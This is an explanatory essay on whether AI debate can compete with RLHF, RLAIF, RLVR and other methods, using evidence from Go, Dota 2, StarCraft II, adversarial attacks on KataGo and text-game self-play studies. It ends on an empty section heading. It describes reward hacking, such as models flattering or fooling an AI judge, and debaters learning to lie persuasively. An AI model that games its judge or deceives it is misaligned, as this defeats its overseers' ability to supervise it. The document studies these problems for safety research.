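# Can AI debate compete with other ways of solving hard problems? The evidence from games and beyond

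## What debate is, and what it would have to compete with

AI debate is a way of training AI systems in which two models argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. The verdict determines each model's reward, and training adjusts the models to win more often. The judge may be a person or another model, and may know less than the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method to address a problem of supervision. People can supervise some tasks by demonstrating them, such as picking up a block with a robot arm. When they can't demonstrate a task, such as a backflip in the body of an unfamiliar robot, they can still judge how well it was done. For harder tasks they may be able to do neither, because the answer contains a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second system, rewarded for finding such flaws, could point them out.

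Debate began as a safety proposal. But developers already have other ways of training models, and they have little reason to adopt debate unless it solves problems about as well at a similar cost. Experiments are needed to find out whether it can, and most so far have used games, puzzles and mathematics.

### The protocol

In the simplest version, two debaters, whom Irving and colleagues call Alice and Bob, see the same question. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner. The judge could simply be told to choose the debater who "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Alice and Bob are normally copies of a single model. The model trains by self-play, so each improvement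 also gives it a stronger opponent. Self-play already had a strong record in Go and other games.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. The judge cannot tell from this answer alone whether a better destination exists. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer, and the judge may now lean towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob says that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge's feeling of having heard enough is a poor signal to stop. A judge who stopped the debate after the second statement would have chosen Bali without considering the passport, and one who stopped it after the third would have chosen Alaska without knowing that the passport could be expedited.

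Alice may not change her answer during the debate. If she had answered Bob's suggestion of Bali by proposing Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali would have been a sufficient reply to Alaska. This rule keeps debates short. A complete comparison of destinations would cover beaches, weather, prices and more, with a counterpoint to every point, and the judge could not read the whole tree of arguments. A debate follows only one path through the tree, but each debater chooses the branches that are worst for the other, so the result is evidence about the whole tree. If Alice expects Bob to be capable, her best opening is the destination she can defend against every reply, and training is supposed to teach her to choose it.

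Irving and colleagues state openly that all of this assumes lying is harder than refuting a lie in the debate game. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Their design also lets both debaters defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. Many experiments instead assign one debater the wrong answer, which directly tests whether an honest debater can beat a dishonest one.

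A common modern version gives the two players different jobs. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train one model to act both as proposer, who writes a solution, and as critic, who argues that the solution is wrong. The judge is a smaller language model that is frozen (never updated by training). It gives eight independent verdicts on each debate. The proposer's reward is the fraction *r* of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so if six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. The rewards add up to one, but subtracting one half from each would make the game zero-sum without changing the best strategies.

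### Debate in training and debate at answer time

Debate is part of the training process. After training, the model can answer a question without an opponent or a judge. Irving and colleagues point out that the debate can simply stop once the debaters have stated their answers. The developer therefore pays for the arguments during training, and users do not pay for them again with every question unless the developer also chooses to run debates then to strengthen the answers.

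Researchers also use the word "debate" for a procedure in which several copies of a trained model, or several different models, exchange draft answers and criticisms and then settle on a joint answer. No model needs to win, the exchange doesn't change the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the computation has to be repeated for each new question. If such an exchange improves the answers, it shows that discussion helps existing models, but not that rewarding a model for winning arguments makes it more capable.

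Some experiments fall between the two. In these, models with no training in debate argue before a judge, and researchers measure how often the judge picks the correct side. This tests whether hearing both sides makes the judge more accurate, as debate training requires. The experiments don't show what happens once the debaters start to learn what persuades the judge.

### The rival methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the oldest of the rivals. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score comes from people who rate or compare the model's outputs or, because human time is expensive, from a second model that has learned to predict their ratings. The method doesn't need known correct answers or an automatic check, but it does need people who can recognise good work. Kenton and colleagues cite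 earlier evidence that it can reward answers that are convincing but factually wrong.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, replaces the human rater with a language model that judges the answer. It needs no answer key either, and it is far easier to scale, since a developer can use the same judge for many kinds of task without designing a reward for each. The judge could well be the developer's previous model, supervising the training of the next one. The weakness is reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's errors, for instance by flattering the reader or bragging about its work, instead of doing the task better. Reward then goes up while the quality of the answers stagnates or falls, and the problem grows when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. RLAIF is the closest rival to debate with an AI judge, because the DeepMind protocol without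 its critic is RLAIF.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on an answer key or an automatic check. A mathematics answer scores one point if it matches the reference answer and zero otherwise, while a program is rewarded for passing tests. Because there is no judge to persuade, a model gains nothing by arguing well for a wrong result. Kenton and colleagues use RLVR as an approximate upper limit for their other methods and remark that a developer who had the correct answers would train on them. On this view, debate does not have to beat RLVR where an answer key exists. Debate is better suited to tasks without one, such as summarising very long documents, doing open-ended research, and making decisions that trade one value against another.

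Consultancy, which needs no answer key, is mainly a comparison for experiments. One model argues for its answer before the judge, and nobody replies. Any difference between the results of debate and consultancy therefore suggests how much the opponent matters. Without this comparison, we couldn't tell whether the judge's verdicts improved merely because the judge had more to read.

Best-of-N involves no training. A model produces N answers to a question, a judge scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Researchers use it as a low-compute stand-in for training, because it also favors whatever the judge scores highly, including errors. It needs a judge but no answer key, and every question takes the compute of generating and scoring N answers.

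Majority voting is simpler still. The model answers the same question many times, and the most frequent answer wins. This requires no judge or answer key, but it works only when two answers can be recognised as the same. That is easy for numbers or multiple-choice options but hard for essays, which hardly ever match word for word. Voting also doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

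RLVR is therefore the only method on this list that needs an answer key to run. But whichever method they are testing, researchers need to know the right answers to measure how often a proposer's answers or a judge's verdicts are correct. This is why so many studies of debate use problems with known solutions and withhold those solutions from training. This gives clean measurements, but on tasks where a developer would in practice have chosen RLVR.

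### Two kinds of competitiveness

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two ways a method can be competitive. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over other developers could use it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. A method can meet one standard and fail the other. It might produce an excellent system at ten times the usual cost, or a cheap one that nobody wants to use.

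A safe method that fails on either count may go unused. A developer who spends much more to reach a given level of ability will get there later or have less money left for the next model. Meanwhile, customers can buy a system that a competitor trained more cheaply and less carefully. Hubinger's extreme example is a team that builds no advanced AI, which causes no catastrophe but also doesn't change what others will build.

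OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers published with the original debate proposal, warned that agents trained to debate use more computation than agents trained to answer directly, so debate could lose to less safe methods that need less computation. Irving and colleagues also worried that playing the debate game may take up some of a model's capacity, leaving it weaker than a model of the same size trained only to answer.

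They gave three reasons for hope. First, direct training often also needs a helper network, which the developer later discards, so debate's extra machinery may be less of a handicap than it seems. Second, looking for objections to one's own position is a good way to think, and strong models might do it even without being trained to. Third, answers that nobody can explain may not be worth having, even from a stronger system. Experiments can test the first two. The third is a reason to accept a delay, and it will matter only to developers who are able to wait.

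Relying on human judges severely limits the amount of training data for debate. Hubinger thought the record of self-play in games was a good sign for training competitiveness, but a game program can play millions of games without consulting anyone, whereas a human judge has to read each debate. A model that predicts human verdicts could take over most of the judging, though it would bring new safety problems. Experiments that use a language model as the judge, as at Google DeepMind, avoid most of this human work, but the quality of the result depends on how well that model resists persuasion. Hubinger's optimism about performance competitiveness rested on a mathematical proof about arbitrarily strong debaters, and the same paper concedes that the proof may make little difference for real ones.

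### The standard in late 2026

The products that a debate-trained system would have to match have improved greatly since these arguments appeared. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down when a three-dimensional flow starts out smooth. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found that the equations can break down. A computer checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough that software can verify each step.

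The Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed, and it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it together with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and an internal version of Claude then made advances that went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

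The costs of such results vary widely. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures for that effort: 88 hours of work, 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion output tokens (the word fragments models write in). Willison roughly estimates that this many tokens would cost about $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, though the internal model's real cost is unknown. A month later OpenAI released several hundred further results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average one took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all of them. A rival method therefore has to compete with low running costs as well as high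 ability.

Public accounts of these results contain little about training. OpenAI's October announcement covers the computation spent and points to summaries of the model's reasoning, but does not describe the training method. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, adds that OpenAI began training the model on August 28, only eight days before its agents resolved Navier–Stokes. Understanding AI and International Business Times Australia cover the Riemann proof's mathematics, verification and reception. This evidence is not enough to credit debate with either proof, or to rule out that it played some part in training. The millions of messages between OpenAI's agents do not settle the question, because models can exchange messages while working on a problem without being trained on a judge's verdict.

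Debate's strongest rival, RLVR, can also be used in mathematics, because a program that checks proofs can supply the reward. These two companies may or may not have used one that way. The proofs show what a finished system can now do where a machine can verify the work, but they are much weaker evidence of what the rival methods achieve on tasks that no machine can check.

### What to ask of each experiment

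How much we can learn from an experiment about whether debate is competitive depends first on who or what decides the winner. The rules of Go always determine the right winner of a finished game, and checking against an answer key rarely gives the wrong result, but a person or a language model can be persuaded by a bad argument. Success when the winner is always decided correctly is therefore weak evidence that training would work with a judge who makes mistakes.

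What debate is compared with matters just as much. If a model trained by debate beats the model it started from, the training helped, but almost any sensible training might have done the same. Beating RLAIF with the same judge is better evidence because it isolates the opponent's contribution. Performing nearly as well as RLVR would show that debate can make up for most of what a developer loses by having no answer key.

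Comparisons between debate and other methods also depend on how much training and computation each one gets. In the DeepMind protocol, about half of each training batch goes to the critic, so after the same number of steps the proposer has had roughly half as much training as its counterpart in RLAIF. Debate also requires generating critiques and having a judge read them. The methods can therefore rank differently depending on whether they are compared after equal numbers of steps, at equal computation, or each at its best.

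## Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II: learning by self-play

The case for expecting debate to be a competitive training method began with games. Hubinger pointed to Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II, in which self-play had already produced very strong programs. Programs trained by debate with human judges can play far fewer contests than those did, so they have to learn much more from each one.

Irving and colleagues draw a closer parallel between debate and self-play. Suppose someone asks AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, for the best move in a Go position. A much weaker player can't tell whether the suggested move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show a countermove, the first copy can answer it, and the two can continue until the game ends. Even a novice can then see who has the higher score. On this view, AlphaZero is already a form of debate, with the rules of Go as the judge. As in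 self-play, a debater's opponent would improve along with it, so nobody would have to design exercises of increasing difficulty.

### How the three programs learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started AlphaZero from random play, with no human games and no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. Given a position, its neural network assigns a probability to each move and estimates the final result. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to guide a search of 800 simulated continuations, then favours the moves it explored most. The rules determine the result of each game, scored as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then brings the network's estimates closer to the actual results and its move probabilities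 closer to the search's choices.

AlphaZero trained for Go by playing 21 million games in 34 hours, or about 170 a second. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs) to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. It then beat AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the final version of the work, describes a longer run of 13 days, after which AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

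Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only part of the map. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, used neither human games nor search (The Register, 2018, *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*). It played against its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In 2018 it was playing 180 years' worth of games a day on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores, according to OpenAI. By the end of its ten months of training, it had played for about 45,000 years (OpenAI, 2019). Training took about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, equivalent to a quadrillion operations per second for 770 days (Berner and colleagues, 2019).

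OpenAI Five also relied on human knowledge in other ways. Its reward depended on winning and on events such as heroes dying and the team collecting resources. The researchers chose these events using their knowledge of the game, and found that including them was important for successful training. They also scripted some decisions, such as the order in which heroes buy items, and limited play to 17 of the game's 117 heroes. In April 2019 the program beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although people abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins. Training a new program from scratch with the final setup took only two months and about a fifth of the computation, and the new program beat the original in over 98% of games. Much of the original computation had therefore gone into working out how to train the program.

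StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and guess what their opponent is doing out of sight. DeepMind first trained its program AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. Twelve agents then trained against one another for 44 days, each with 32 TPUs and 16,000 matches running at a time. The final agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

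The human games were critical to this result. In smaller test runs, an agent trained without them reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. An agent that made full use of human data reached 1,540. Plain self-play could also go round in circles, with strategy A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Vinyals and colleagues therefore built a league of twelve agents. Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, trained against themselves and past players, with extra games against the opponents that were hardest to beat. The other nine were "exploiters", trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

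### From rules to judges

All three programs learned from results that nobody could dispute, whereas the judge of a debate can be wrong. Random mistakes would do limited harm. Suppose a judge picks the wrong winner at random in one debate out of ten. A debater who deserves to win with probability *p* then wins with probability 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), which equals 0.1 + 0.8*p*. This probability still rises with *p*, so the best strategy stays the same, though training needs more debates to find it. Systematic mistakes, however, change the best strategy. If the judge tends to believe whoever cites more figures, citing figures helps a debater win whether or not the figures are true, and more training makes the debaters better at it.

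The games also support debate's strongest rival, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The rules of Go determine who won, so AlphaZero's reward could be checked automatically, as in RLVR. Its success shows how strong a program can become by playing against itself when the result of each game is certain.

Statements in an argument also differ from moves in a game because they can be false. A debater can misdescribe a document or invent a step in a proof, and the opponent then has to expose the falsehood in terms that the judge can follow. A Go player cannot pretend that a stone stands on an empty point, and AlphaZero's software gives illegal moves a probability of zero. Debaters also have more options than AlphaZero, which chooses among at most 362 moves in Go (361 points on the board, or a pass). This is a smaller difficulty and not a fatal one in itself, since AlphaStar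 had roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

Another problem in StarCraft could also arise in language. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft and uses them badly. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps that would make aircraft worthwhile, which is one reason AlphaStar needed human examples. Similarly, a debater that wins with short, confident arguments might lose when it first tries longer, more careful ones, and give them up before they start to work.

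Winning is the goal in Go, but in debate it is a stand-in for giving a correct answer. Two equally matched debaters each win about half the time however good they are, so their win rate doesn't show whether their answers are improving. Silver and colleagues also trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so their results leave open whether skill in one contest carries over to other tasks.

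Rewarding only victory can also encourage gambling. Irving and colleagues point out that a losing Go player may start a large fight that will probably make the defeat worse but could turn the game. A losing debater might look for a subtle argument that proves important, which would help the judge, or might try a lie. They suggest that the judge could give graded scores, such as 0.4 to one debater and −0.4 to the other, so that debaters no longer benefit from gambles that lower their average score. But the judge would then have to decide how clearly a debater won, as well as who won.

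### The price of human verdicts

Berner and colleagues expected their methods to work in any continuous zero-sum contest between two teams, if hundreds of thousands of copies of the contest could run in parallel. OpenAI warned that collecting so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". Debates before a human judge cannot be run in parallel on that scale.

Judging a million debates at ten minutes each would take people about 167,000 hours, or about 83 working years of 2,000 hours. At the same rate, judging as many debates as AlphaZero played games of Go would take 1,750 working years.

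Debate may need far fewer contests. The debaters start as language models that have already learned from human writing, which makes them more like AlphaStar than AlphaZero. A large developer could also afford a million verdicts, which would cost about $6.7 million at an assumed wage of $40 an hour. That is close to Willison's rough estimate for the cost of the tokens in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort. Judges who can follow a dispute in research mathematics would cost far more, if the developer could find enough of them, and every new training run produces new debates to judge.

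Waiting for verdicts can also slow learning. In small-scale experiments on the early part of Dota training, Berner and colleagues found that learning slowed significantly when the data came from a version of the network about eight updates old, a delay of only a few minutes. Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, so a developer may not be able to make up for scarce verdicts by reusing them. Debate training might tolerate more delay than Dota did. A developer could also generate a large batch of debates, send them to thousands of judges at once, and update the model when the verdicts return, but each update would still have to wait for people to read the debates. Irving and colleagues feared that a less safe system trained entirely in simulation could gather experience much faster.

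Their remedy was to leave most of the judging to a model that predicts human verdicts. If people read one debate in a hundred, a million debates take about 1,700 hours of human work, less than one working year. The predictor may not need to be as capable as the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers can check the predictor by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same debates.

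That check covers only past debates. The debaters keep learning, and training favours whatever arguments the predictor overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. A predictor that agreed with people on 95% of last month's debates may be wrong about nearly all of this month's if the debaters have since found a kind of argument that fools it. The opponent can point out the trick, but this helps only if the opponent notices it and the predictor accepts the explanation. Regular human checks on the newest debates would reduce the danger but would take more human hours.

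### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program whose network is right nearly all the time. KataGo had learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

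Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked this tactic and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, and then captured the whole ring. The new adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move, the adversary won 72% of the time.

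Human amateurs could beat the adversary, even though it beat KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. This is the same kind of circle that the AlphaStar team worried about. Human experts also learned the ring attack and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, a player at this equilibrium has no weakness an opponent could exploit. But the proof does not cover a real network with limited training, and KataGo was still far from equilibrium even though it played better than any human.

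Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of repairing the weakness. KataGo's developer had already introduced the simplest, starting a small share of the self-play games from positions typical of the ring attack. The program then defended well against the original adversary, but a new one trained by Tseng and colleagues won 91% of its games against a December 2023 version at a moderate level of search. It used an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The developer then added examples of the newer attacks to the training, but another adversary, which used a larger ring, still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched heavily.

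For their own repair, the researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender over nine rounds. The final defender could beat every attacker it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, won 81% of games against it when the defender used a moderate amount of search. More search made the defender harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues also built a program on a transformer, the type of network that language models use, in case KataGo's older design caused the weakness. Ring attacks beat that program too.

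With the network design ruled out, the researchers named self-play as a likely cause. Training only against an opponent that is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. If both sides misjudge rings, neither exploits the mistake, so training doesn't correct it.

This matters for debate because Irving and colleagues expect honest answers from play that is close to optimal. They acknowledged that no theory guarantees self-play will reach that level. They also described how it might fail. Both debaters could become honest and lose their skill at exposing lies because they no longer meet any. One could then return to lying and win for a while. The Go results add a failure that can persist without this cycle. When the proposer and the critic are copies of one model, they may overlook the same errors, and a judge who relies on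 the critic will accept those errors.

Blind spots may do less damage to competitiveness than to safety. KataGo remained far better than people in ordinary games despite its blind spots, and a debate-trained model with rare ones could still be very useful. They would matter most where someone is looking for them, or where one undetected error could do serious harm.

A developer could train exploiters for debate, as the AlphaStar team did for StarCraft, but this would require more computing. Nine of the twelve agents in AlphaStar's league were exploiters, and they ran on the same hardware as the main agents, so they used about three quarters of the agents' computing. League training made the main agents steadily better against test opponents that followed particular human strategies. It is less clear how well they would have withstood determined attempts to exploit them. Vinyals and colleagues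 tested them online under anonymous accounts, and acknowledged that these matches did not directly measure how far someone could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

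## Small text games that improve reasoning on other tasks

AlphaZero's success left open whether skill gained in one contest carries over to other tasks. Debate depends on such transfer, because rewarding a model for winning arguments is meant to make it better at answering questions even when nobody is arguing. Language models make it possible to test for transfer, since the same model can practise a game and then be tested on mathematics. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this with three small games.

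The games included tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players gets one card, the third stays hidden, and the players bet, call or fold. In the negotiation game, two players trade goods such as wood and gold, which they value differently, and each tries to increase the value of their own holdings.

### The training loop

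A single model plays both sides, and its instructions specify which player it is. On each turn it reads the state of the game as text, writes out its reasoning and states a move. The game software then updates the position for the other side. When the game ends, the winner receives +1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw, and nobody scores the reasoning separately. Training makes the winner's text, including its reasoning, more likely and the loser's text less likely.

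The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win by that player is weaker evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the reward for each player position in each game and subtract it from the result. If the first player has been averaging 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. Debate training may need a similar correction, since a proposer and a critic rarely have equal chances of winning.

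Each run had only 400 updates of 128 samples, which took about 25 hours on eight H100 graphics processors for the smallest model. If each of those 51,200 samples were a whole debate, a human judge who spent ten minutes on each would need about 8,500 hours, or a little over four working years. This is much more encouraging for debate with human judges than AlphaZero's 21 million games, although the text games always produced a correct verdict.

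### What improved

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on eight benchmarks that contain no games. Six cover mathematics: MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math, the 2023 AMC competition, and the harder 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. For comparison, the researchers trained the smaller models to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. The table gives average scores across the eight benchmarks, in percent.

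| Model | Before training | Imitating expert games | Self-play on three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The largest gain was 10.5 percentage points. Self-play did better than imitation for every model, and adding 27,000 more expert games to the imitation data made little difference. Still, imitation alone produced more than half of the gain for both Qwen models.

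The three models with large gains are "base" models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions. The other two had already had such training and gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Some of the base models' improvement probably came from learning to work through a task and answer in the required form. Before training, the 4B model's games lasted only 1.7 moves on average, which suggests it often lost by making an illegal move. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, it won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. A developer's ordinary training would teach a model to follow the rules without having it compete in games.

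The benchmark gains also depended on the opponent. When Liu and colleagues trained the 4B model on Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its benchmark average ended at 33.4, slightly below where it started. Self-play on poker alone raised the average to 43.4. In self-play the win rate stayed close to 50% because the opponent kept improving. The opponent also keeps improving in debate training, so this result favours debate over training a proposer against a critic that never changes.

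### Why poker might help with mathematics

Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to three habits. Case-by-case analysis means listing the possibilities and working through each. A poker player holding the jack compares folding with calling, and a student solving an equation tries *n* = 0, then *n* = 1, and so on. Expected-value calculation means weighing each outcome by its probability. If calling a bet is certain to lose two chips and folding loses one, the player should fold. Pattern recognition means noticing regularities, such as that an opponent always bets when holding a king, or that three consecutive whole numbers always add up to a multiple of three.

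To find these habits, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 samples of the model's reasoning and asked it to name recurring patterns. They then used it to look for the three habits in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions, and checked some of its classifications by hand. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Pattern recognition appeared in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions. Expected-value calculation appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, because fewer mathematics problems call for it.

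These counts fit the explanation but don't establish it. Case-by-case analysis is common in mathematics, so similar percentages don't show that the habit came from poker. A solution can also display a habit and still be wrong. One sample solution offered as an example of transfer finds the average of a product by multiplying the averages, which is generally invalid when numbers are drawn without replacement, as in that problem. A stronger test would be to suppress one habit during game training and check whether the mathematics scores fell.

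The team's web summary, also called *SPIRAL*, describes the training as drawing out abilities "already latent in pretrained models". If so, the games mostly train a model to use abilities it already has, which would help explain why models with more prior training gained so little.

### Stratagem: rewarding reasoning that might transfer

A model can win at poker by learning that a king beats a queen, which is no help in algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, kept SPIRAL's three games but changed the reward to favour more general reasoning. GPT-4 reads a sample of the games and gives two scores. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent from turn to turn. If *A* is the result of the game after subtracting the running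 average, the model learns from

*A* × φ + 0.2 × ψ.

A win worth 0.6 with φ = 0.5 and ψ = 1 therefore counts as 0.5. Because φ shrinks losses as well as wins, the formula has the odd side effect of penalizing a player who loses while reasoning abstractly more than one who loses while talking only about kings and queens.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with Stratagem and compared the result with their own run of SPIRAL's code. Stratagem scored higher on eight of nine benchmarks. On MATH500, the untrained model scored 65.8%, SPIRAL 71.0% and Stratagem 76.0%. On AMC, the scores in the same order were 50%, 45% and 60%. Stratagem also raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 67.9% to 77.9%, though SPIRAL reached 77.4%. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the score rose from 10% to 20%, so the model solved six problems instead of three.

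Stratagem's lead over SPIRAL depends heavily on that rerun. On the eight benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, Feng and colleagues' results average 37.5 for SPIRAL and 43.3 for Stratagem, but Liu and colleagues reported 44.5 for SPIRAL with the same base model. The two teams' tests were not identical, so this doesn't show that SPIRAL is better, but it makes Stratagem's advantage uncertain. Feng and colleagues also used the same benchmarks to compare five values of the weight on ψ, and the value they kept, 0.2, did best overall. At 0.3, the AMC score dropped to 47.5%.

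Stratagem adds a fallible judge, GPT-4, to the training, although the game software still determines the winner. GPT-4's instructions give "expected value" as an example of highly abstract language, so a model could raise its score just by using the phrase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly agreed with GPT-4's scores on about 200 games, and five human annotators also rated Stratagem's reasoning above SPIRAL's, but impressive vocabulary could have swayed all of these judges. The benchmark gains are better evidence that the model learned more than vocabulary, because benchmark answers are either right or wrong.

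### Games against mathematics problems

Feng and colleagues did not compare Stratagem with RLVR on mathematics, but Liu and colleagues did so for SPIRAL by using RLVR to train another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on Math-12k, a set of mathematics problems with known answers. RLVR raised the eight-benchmark average from 34.0 to 46.0, and self-play on games raised it to 44.5. Self-play therefore produced about seven eighths of RLVR's gain without training on any mathematics problems. On the six mathematics benchmarks alone, RLVR averaged 44.6 and self-play averaged 42.9.

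The comparison did not match the two methods on computing, and Liu and colleagues report the computing time for SPIRAL but not for the RLVR run. If RLVR needed a tenth of the computing, a developer with enough mathematics problems would have no reason to use games as a substitute, but if it needed ten times as much, games would be far more efficient. The result is therefore modest evidence of performance competitiveness for a small model, and very little evidence about training competitiveness.

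Combining the methods worked better than either alone. Games followed by RLVR reached 46.5, and RLVR followed by games reached 48.1. But the combined runs also had more training, so a longer run of RLVR alone might have gained as much.

In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a comparison at equal compute, though with imitation instead of RLVR. They used language models to write 26 new games and had Qwen3-32B play them against itself. They then trained smaller models on Qwen3-32B's play of these games, its play of SPIRAL's three games, or its solutions to ordinary reasoning problems, using the same number of tokens each time. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.5 on a set of 13 benchmarks before this training. Afterward it scored 62.5 with the new games, 60.8 with ordinary problems and 60.6 with SPIRAL's games. The new games also improved its mathematics more than the ordinary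 problems did, although 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. For Mistral-Nemo, a weaker model, ordinary problems worked better than games, by 5.8 points.

Self-play after this imitation added between 0.3 and 2.8 points, depending on the model. For Qwen3-4B-Base it added 2.4, compared with 17.0 from imitation. Most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model, which can't help a developer whose model is already the strongest available.

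Some competing methods also need no human answer key. In *R-Zero*, a model writes its own practice problems and learns from them. *R-Diverse* (2026) compared several methods by training Qwen3-4B-Base and testing it on seven mathematics benchmarks. The model averaged 42.6 before training, 47.0 after SPIRAL and 49.1 after R-Zero. R-Diverse's own method, a newer form of self-play, reached 52.6 with more rounds of training.

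### How far the skill carries

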